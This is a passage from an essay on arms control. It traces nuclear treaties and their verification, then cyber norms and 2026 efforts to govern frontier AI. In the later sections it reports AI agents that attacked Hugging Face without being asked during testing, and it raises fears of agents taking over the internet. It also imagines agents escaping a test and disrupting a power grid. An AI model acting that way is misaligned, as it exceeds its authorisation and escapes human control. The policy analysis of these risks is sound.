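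A mistaken belief in a race could still start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it sees the United States doing so. This could happen even if the Chinese government did not believe in superintelligence, as long as it thought that American leaders did and it feared what they would do with a lead.

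## What nuclear arms control tried and achieved

When a technology rewards striking first, governments can try to remove the reward. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades protecting their own weapons, signing treaties to limit the most threatening weapons, and looking for ways to keep a mistake from starting a war.

### Protecting weapons

In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25, according to Michael Gerson's chapter in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013). American officials still worried about a surprise attack, because a few bombs might destroy a much larger force on the ground. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel of government advisers, concluded that the American force might not survive such an attack.

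The United States responded without waiting for an agreement. It kept some bombers in the air at all times. Its early missiles could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, so it replaced them with solid-fuel Minuteman missiles in hardened silos spread over a wide area. It also put Polaris missiles on submarines. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was protecting its missiles too. When senators asked why he did not want those missiles to be vulnerable, he replied that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they thought they themselves were vulnerable to attack.

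Submarines have lasted best of these measures, while more accurate missiles have made silos vulnerable. The airborne bombers were safe from attack, but the United States stopped flying them with nuclear weapons in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium.

### Schelling's case for cooperation between enemies

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960, Schelling argued that enemies could cooperate on weapons without trusting each other. Both superpowers wanted to avoid a war that began by mistake or because each feared the other would strike first. Each could benefit from giving up some ability to attack by surprise if the other did the same. Schelling compared this to how ancient rulers who hated each other exchanged hostages to keep the peace.

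Arms control could therefore mean more weapons, fewer weapons or different ones. Missiles that can destroy cities but not other missiles are useful for retaliation but nearly useless for a first strike, so both sides might be safer if each had many of them. Schelling also thought that cheating mattered more when arsenals were small. If two countries agreed to keep ten single-warhead missiles each and one hid another 20, the cheater could aim three warheads at each of its rival's missiles. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the cheater would have a 92 percent chance of destroying all ten. If the limit were 1,000 missiles each, the same 20 hidden missiles would make almost no difference.

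Schelling saw several difficulties with his proposal. A reconnaissance satellite can warn a defender or find targets for an attacker, so experts may disagree about whether to ban it. By the time diplomats have agreed on a rule, new technology may have reversed the reason for it. To prove they were complying, governments might also have to reveal more than they could tolerate.

Schelling hoped for informal restraint, in which each side held back for as long as the other did. His main example was a pause in nuclear testing that had begun in 1958 without a signed agreement. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961. His prediction that simple, obvious limits would last longer than finely drawn ones held up better. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it,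 and none of them has tested in those places since.

### The treaties and how each side checked compliance

| Agreement | Main limits | How each side checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and other remote sensors | The United States left in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites and other remote sensors | Expired in 1977, though both sides continued to observe it |
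| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, then remote sensors | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspectors, exchanges of data, remote sensors | Expired in 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | No land-based missiles with MIRVs; 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | Inspectors, as under START I | Never took effect |
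| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Inspectors until 2020, exchanges of data until 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |

Early agreements limited things that satellites could count, such as silos, submarines and large radars. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors until the late 1980s. Both sides promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them.

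### Limiting missile defence

The ABM Treaty rested on the argument that even a weak missile defence can help an attacker. In his foreword to *Strategic Stability*, Schelling credits McNamara with eventually persuading the Soviet government of this. At a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin had angrily rejected McNamara's argument because he considered defence moral and attack immoral.

Cost and poor performance probably helped to change minds about missile defence. Neither side had a defence that could stop a large attack, and either could overwhelm the other's defence by adding warheads. The United States built the one site it was allowed, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow.

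In 1983 the United States used satellites to detect the most serious violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. Detection worked well, but the treaty gave the United States no way to force a remedy except to withdraw.

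President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it prohibited a nationwide defence, which he wanted against countries such as North Korea. No sudden arms race followed, and American and Russian arsenals continued to shrink. In 2018, however, President Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He blamed the American withdrawal for them, though he may have wanted them anyway. The United States today has 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed at one site. The technology therefore seems to have limited American defences more than the treaty did, though Golden Dome could change that.

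### The failure to stop MIRVs

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun testing MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, during the talks. American negotiators proposed to ban testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union refused. Soviet negotiators proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up. Satellites could not have verified the production ban, because they could not detect whether a factory was making MIRVs.

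American officials were also reluctant to give up a technology in which they were ahead, but their lead lasted only about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads, which put American silos at risk. Over the 1970s, the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled and the number of Soviet ones roughly tripled, while the number of launchers changed much less. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

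SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number of missiles with MIRVs. Neither side could see inside the other's missiles, so negotiators agreed that if a type of missile had ever been tested with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. The treaty was never ratified, mainly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both sides mostly kept to its limits until 1986.

START II would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, the most dangerous combination in Jervis's scheme. Compliance would have been much harder for Russia than for the United States. Russia kept most of its strategic warheads on such missiles and would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead ones to reach the permitted total. The United States kept many of its warheads on submarines, where MIRVs remained legal. The Russian parliament approved the treaty only in 2000, and on condition that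 the ABM Treaty remained in force. Russia renounced START II the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect.

The United States went on to do much of what START II required. It retired the MX missile in 2005 and by 2014 had reduced every Minuteman to one warhead. Russia kept its land-based MIRVs and built new ones. Reducing the warheads made the Minuteman force a less tempting target whatever Russia did, so it made sense without a treaty. The reduction is also easier to reverse than a treaty would have been, because some of the missiles can still carry three warheads.

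### The rise and collapse of the INF Treaty

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20 missiles, each with three warheads, that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded with American cruise missiles and with the Pershing II, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Soviet leaders feared that a Pershing attack could kill them before they could order retaliation.

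The INF Treaty abolished all these missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, including 1,846 Soviet missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction and monitored a missile factory in each country from outside its gates. A total ban was easier to check than a limit, because a single banned missile found anywhere was proof of a violation.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied that the missile's range exceeded 500 kilometres and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The right to inspect had ended in 2001, after both sides had destroyed their missiles. Inspectors might not have settled the matter, because they could visit only places that each country had declared.

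Another American reason for leaving the treaty was that China had never joined it and had built many missiles of the banned ranges, while the United States could have none on land. The Trump administration withdrew in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile the same month. The United States has since sent launchers for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia has stationed a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, in Belarus.

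### Hotlines, notices and locks

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments set up a direct link for typed messages. It proved useful during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why he had sent aircraft towards the ship.

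A hotline helps only if someone answers and there is time to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union is known to have used the hotline between them to check the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

In his 1960 essay, Schelling suggested that the superpowers go beyond a communications link and station observers in each other's country before any crisis, so that the observers could quickly confirm that an explosion was an accident or that no attack was being prepared. The superpowers never went that far, but in 1971 they agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and unidentified objects on their warning systems. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres that exchange notices around the clock, and from 1988 they gave at least a day's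 notice of long-range missile tests.

A government can receive notice of a launch and fail to pass it on to its radar crews. Norway had told Russia and other countries weeks before it launched a research rocket in January 1995, but the news did not reach Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Yeltsin the case he would use to authorise retaliation. The rocket flew away from Russia, and the alarm ended within minutes. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it never opened.

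Locks address the separate danger of someone using a weapon without permission. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft with very few American guards. That December a Pentagon official described the locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. This was close to Schelling's idea of cooperation, since each country benefits when its enemy keeps control of the enemy's own weapons.

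Military commanders worried that a lock might stop them from firing when ordered to. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the codes on Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, though the Air Force denied it. American submarines had no locks of this kind until the 1990s. No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded without authorisation, but it is hard to say how much the locks contributed. They would not have prevented a launch if a false alarm had persuaded a president to order one.

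### De-alerting

*World nuclear forces* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on missiles kept on high alert, just over half of all deployed warheads. De-alerting means making such missiles slower to fire, for example by storing the warheads elsewhere. If launching took several hours, a ten-minute false alarm would be over before a president could launch.

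The main objection to de-alerting is that it could create a new race in a crisis. Suppose each side needs 24 hours to put its warheads back on its missiles, and one starts six hours before the other notices. It would finish first, and for six hours it could attack an enemy whose land-based missiles were still useless. Fear of this could lead both sides to re-arm at the first sign of trouble, and each would see the other doing so.

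Supporters reply that a country with armed submarines at sea could still retaliate during those six hours, so its rival would gain little by re-arming first. This argument is strong for the United States but weaker for Russia, which usually has fewer submarines on patrol, and for any country that doubts its submarines can stay hidden.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles that were already due for retirement, and withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas. Gorbachev announced similar steps within days. The two leaders acted without a treaty or inspections. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes and neither side could check whether the other had complied. Most American and Russian land-based missiles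 remain ready to launch. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball calls on the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

### No-first-use pledges

China promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If every nuclear power made the same promise and believed the others, none would have a reason to strike pre-emptively. China has proposed a joint pledge by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but critics call this unenforceable and possibly counterproductive, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026).

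The Soviet Union's record shows why governments are sceptical of no-first-use pledges. It made one in 1982, but East German documents made public after the Cold War showed that the Warsaw Pact had planned to use nuclear weapons early in a European war. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. The United States has never made one, partly because its allies rely on American nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion.

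A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first can affect which weapons a country builds and how it deploys them, which rivals can observe. A country that intends only to retaliate needs weapons that can survive an attack, and has less use for ones that can fire quickly or destroy missile silos. For decades China had a small arsenal and was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles. This was better evidence of its intentions than its pledge, although China was also poor and could not easily have built a first-strike force.

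This evidence is now weaker. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026) reports that by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields. Missiles in known locations are vulnerable, so China may want to be able to launch them on warning of an attack. Chinese officials could regard such a launch as retaliation, consistent with their pledge, but if the warning were false, it would be a first strike.

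### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Trump ignored the offer. American officials argued that the treaty did not include China or limit Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. Verification had been weakening for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both countries said they were still observing the numerical limits.

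Nothing has replaced the inspections, in which inspectors chose a missile and checked how many warheads it had. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't show whether the missiles in 400 silos carry 400 warheads or 1,200. The launch notices and the exchange centres continue because separate agreements cover them. The day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to resume high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021.

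China is the main obstacle to a successor treaty. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620 (news.at, *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu*, 2026). China may have as many intercontinental missiles as either Russia or the United States by 2030. It has long argued that the two larger powers should make deep cuts first.

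The new silos may be meant to protect China's deterrent. If 300 of them held one warhead each, an attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would need 600, well over a third of what New START allowed. But the same missiles would look threatening if they carried several warheads each, and American planners cannot see how many they carry. Schelling's warning that the same weapon can be good or bad for stability applies here, but China and the United States have barely begun to discuss the problem. They last held formal arms control talks in November 2023, and China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

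Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three large nuclear powers. If the United States wants as many weapons as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States, both can be satisfied only if China has none. A deal would be possible if each country wanted only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, but a joint attack by two enemies is harder to survive than an attack by one.

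The wider system is also in trouble. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament. Its review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads.

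On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set out no steps towards limits. It also notes that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. That could be a sign of flexibility or an omission. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

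In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball notes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and he proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches, since Russia already has agreements on this with both the United States and China. China also voluntarily gave notice of its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious idea is for the United States, Russia and China to stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach soon. Without verification, such a promise could break down as soon as one country suspected another of cheating.

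### Did the agreements restrain anyone?

Sceptics argue that governments gave up only what they did not want. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, five years before SALT I froze them. The ABM Treaty limited defences that did not work well. When both sides wanted a weapon, as with MIRVs, negotiators failed to ban it. The world's arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, but mostly after the Cold War ended. The START treaties limited deployed weapons and did not require either side to dismantle any warheads.

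The INF Treaty is the best evidence that arms control can limit weapons that militaries want. It eliminated modern missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had just paid for, and after it collapsed, the United States and Russia both built missiles it had banned. For the United States, at least, the treaty seems to have prevented deployments that military planners wanted. But it also depended on political change. Gorbachev accepted far larger Soviet cuts than earlier leaders would have, and the same terms would have been impossible in 1980.

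In an assurance game, a treaty with inspections can convince each side that the other will hold back, so it may make possible the restraint that both already want. This contradicts the sceptics' further assumption that a treaty does nothing if both sides already want restraint. Better information could have made a large difference during the supposed missile gap. Satellites later provided much of that information. They would have done so without any treaty, but the promise not to interfere with them made them more dependable.

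The end of New START may show whether the treaty was restraining the United States and Russia. If they stay near 1,550 deployed warheads each for several years, the limit probably suited them both. If both quickly add warheads to existing missiles, the treaty was probably holding them back. China's build-up will make the result hard to interpret, because the United States might add warheads in response to China, and Russia might then do the same in response to the United States.

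## Rules tried for cyber operations and artificial intelligence

Nuclear treaties worked best when they limited objects that the other side could count. Malware and AI models are files that can be copied, so most rules for them have been promises about how governments and companies will behave.

### Norms at the United Nations

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. Under these norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer break-ins. They should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for attacks, and they should help countries that ask for it.

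On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow these norms. The same day, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

The norm on infrastructure also does little to cover preparations for an attack, because it applies to activity that breaks international law and intentionally causes damage. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group inside American infrastructure networks, has caused no known disruption, so China could argue that it has complied.

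A later group of experts failed to agree in 2017, partly over whether a country could use force in self-defence against a cyberattack. The General Assembly then started two competing sets of talks, one proposed by Russia and one by the United States. Participants in both endorsed the 2015 norms in 2021. In July 2025, participants in a further round of talks agreed to create what Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes as the first permanent UN mechanism on international cyber security.

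The UN's new Global Mechanism on ICT security will meet every year and review its work every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the opening session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the first full meeting in July, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Western governments have generally preferred to apply the existing norms. Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that the forum could stall, as earlier talks did, if consensus means unanimity.

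The UN keeps a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. The directory may help governments prove who carried out an attack, a problem that a binding treaty would not solve. Contact is most useful when an attack passes through an uninvolved country, because that country can help trace the source before the victim retaliates against the wrong government.

### The Obama–Xi agreement

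In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not restrict spying for national security. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before and was threatening sanctions.

The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China and found that their successful break-ins fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the publicity about Chinese hacking had also contributed. Some hackers may have become harder to detect.

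By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and the two countries had begun a trade war. Commercial theft probably fell for a time, but the agreement was at most one of several causes. It was hard to enforce because whether a theft violated it depended on the theft's purpose. A stolen design for a jet engine could help an air force, an airliner manufacturer or both, and an investigator who traced the break-in might never learn who received the files.

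### Export controls on intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, added systems for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software" to its list. The main aim was to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

Security researchers objected when the United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015. To warn a foreign company about a flaw, a researcher often has to send a program that shows how to exploit it. Sending that program might have required an export licence under the proposed rule, and waiting for the licence would have left the flaw open for longer. The member countries exempted flaw reports and emergency responses in 2017, and the American rule took effect in 2022.

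Export controls can affect a company that depends on legal sales. Italy withdrew the surveillance company Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked emails revealed its customers. But the controls do not stop governments from building their own tools, and customs officers cannot see a file cross a border. The controls therefore limit the spread of cyber weapons to weaker states more than they limit competition between the strongest ones.

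### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

When an American agency finds a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying and attack. Officials from several agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the government published in 2017. They consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is to American intelligence.

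Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws secret for three years. If rivals independently find 4 percent of them, in line with the finding on browser flaws that Axelrod and Iliev cite, American users are exposed to about four attacks that disclosure would have prevented, while the agency alone knows of the other 96 flaws. If AI lets rivals find 60 percent, users are exposed to 60 such attacks, so better AI strengthens the case for disclosure.

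The calculation leaves out the risk of theft. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before warning Microsoft in early 2017. Microsoft released a patch in March, and in April unknown hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Many users had not installed the patch, so attackers were able to use the tool in the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks that spring and summer.

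The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept, so outsiders cannot judge how strongly the process favours disclosure.

China, by contrast, has since 2021 required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, which could give its intelligence services time to use them before a patch is ready. American disclosure may still be worthwhile, because a patch also stops any rival that had found the flaw from using it. Disclosure differs in this way from scrapping a missile, which leaves an opponent's missiles untouched.

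### Persistent engagement

In 2018, the United States adopted persistent engagement, a policy of confronting hackers in foreign networks. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two of its main theorists, argued that threats of punishment cannot deter most cyber operations because intrusions happen every day and each is too small to justify serious retaliation. They proposed that the United States continually disrupt its opponents' operations to make hackers spend their time rebuilding tools and defending themselves.

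American forces reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian propaganda organisation during the November 2018 elections. They have also searched the networks of allied countries at their governments' invitation, including Ukraine's in the months before the 2022 invasion, and published some of the malware they found. Publishing it lets companies block it everywhere, which makes attacks harder without damaging anything in a rival country.

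The policy did not prevent large intrusions. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had entered American agencies' networks by tampering with an update from the software company SolarWinds. Volt Typhoon also stayed in some American networks throughout the policy's first years. Nobody can observe how many intrusions there would have been without the policy, so supporters can still argue that there would have been more.

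The researcher Jason Healey argued in 2019 that the effect of the US policy of disrupting rivals' cyber operations depends on how those rivals respond. The competition calms if they reduce their operations, but if each side answers with more intrusions than it suffered, both become less secure, as in Schelling's model of two warning systems.

Persistent engagement may also encourage rivals to attack sooner. If American teams keep finding and exposing rivals' tools, those tools stay useful for less time, which in Axelrod and Iliev's model is a reason to use them at once. There is no clear example of this so far.

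### Human control of nuclear launch

The rules governments have tried for AI begin with nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Peru in November 2024.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the Peru accord as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House's summary covered only the decision to use the weapons. Under that wording, a country could still use AI to judge warning data and recommend a launch. A president with less than ten minutes to decide might accept the recommendation without being able to check it. Even the Soviet Perimeter system would arguably have complied, because it left the final step to a crew in a bunker.

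Trump and Xi extended the principle to military decisions generally at their Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major. It also quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi said AI should remain under human control.

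Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation, because a machine and a person can send the same launch order. A government could keep the change secret if it automated its weapons to save time, but if its aim was to make its threats more believable, it would have to announce the change and so break the pledge openly.

### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to slow down AI development itself. His reasons were that AI was speeding up progress by helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the ways powerful AI might fail, but that an extra year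 or two would now be very useful.

Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone else's consent. An agreement among companies may need government help, because competition law often prevents rivals from jointly holding back their products.

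Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new capabilities would restrain the race to deploy but not the race to build, and it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

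According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, President Trump refused to slow down and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. China's state-run Global Times dismissed the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The restrictions make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they give China less reason to do the same.

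### What the evaluators can see

In October 2026 Anthropic opened its offices and internal systems to six staff of the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders can examine information that is too sensitive to publish, then report their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions but can remove narrowly defined details. METR may publicly dispute the removals. METR cannot see customer data, legally protected documents or the architecture of the models.

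Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could say, and that experts worry about companies choosing their own evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but thinks companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised.

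METR's reports could still help rivals cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company has less to gain from speeding up if its competitors would quickly find out. But the companies have not agreed on a maximum rate of progress, so METR has no such limit to check.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law in November that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and pace development more generally. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Thezvi replies that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would, the obstacle is verification, and if not, a treaty with perfect inspections would not change his mind.

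### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI). The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

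The one-page accord calls for each company to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside evaluator then examines the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

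Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. If one company's evaluator spends three months looking for problems and another's spends three days, both companies can claim to comply. Customers and rivals would learn little from such claims, so the accord does not yet give a careful company much assurance that its competitors are careful too. The accord also sets no limit on speed, and Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

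The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop shared standards. These could later become law, which would be a larger change than anything in the accord.

### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, the American delegation wanted to talk about runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated this as theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that China tends to see an American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. In May 2026, both governments became more interested, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could break into computer systems.

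In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that only the American one uses the term "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

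On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough, days after Washington tightened its technology restrictions. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working or that the dialogue had met separately from the summit.

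In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that the channel would work only if each government first made its companies report serious incidents and the two then agreed on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests passing on cases of serious harm, such as an AI accidentally shutting down a hospital.

The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and disrupted a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might think an attack had begun. A prompt warning, with technical details that helped them stop the agents, would be evidence that the disruption was an accident. A bare denial would be less convincing, because an attacker would also deny it.

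### What inspectors could count

Agreements on cyber tools and AI are harder to verify than nuclear ones because the important parts are easier to hide and copy.

| | Nuclear forces | Cyber tools | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What outsiders can count** | Silos, submarines, bombers and test explosions | Almost nothing | Large data centres, their power supply and some chip sales |
| **What they need inside access to learn** | How many warheads a missile carries | Which tools exist and which networks they can enter | What the chips are computing and how capable unreleased models are |
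| **What an inspection might give away** | Little, if inspectors only count warheads | The flaw, which the target could then repair | Methods or models that a rival could copy |
| **How a country could prove disarmament** | Inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed | It could disclose the flaw, but not prove that it had no others | Inspectors could watch chips being destroyed, but copies of a model might survive |

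A treaty limiting the number of cyber weapons would be almost impossible to check, because an inspector who examined a weapon closely enough to understand it would learn how to defend against it. A government therefore could not prove how many it had without making some of them useless. Under New START, by contrast, an inspector could count a missile's warheads and leave the missile usable.

Compliance with AI rules is easier to verify in one respect, because training the most advanced models takes many specialised chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep a log of each large training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the log.

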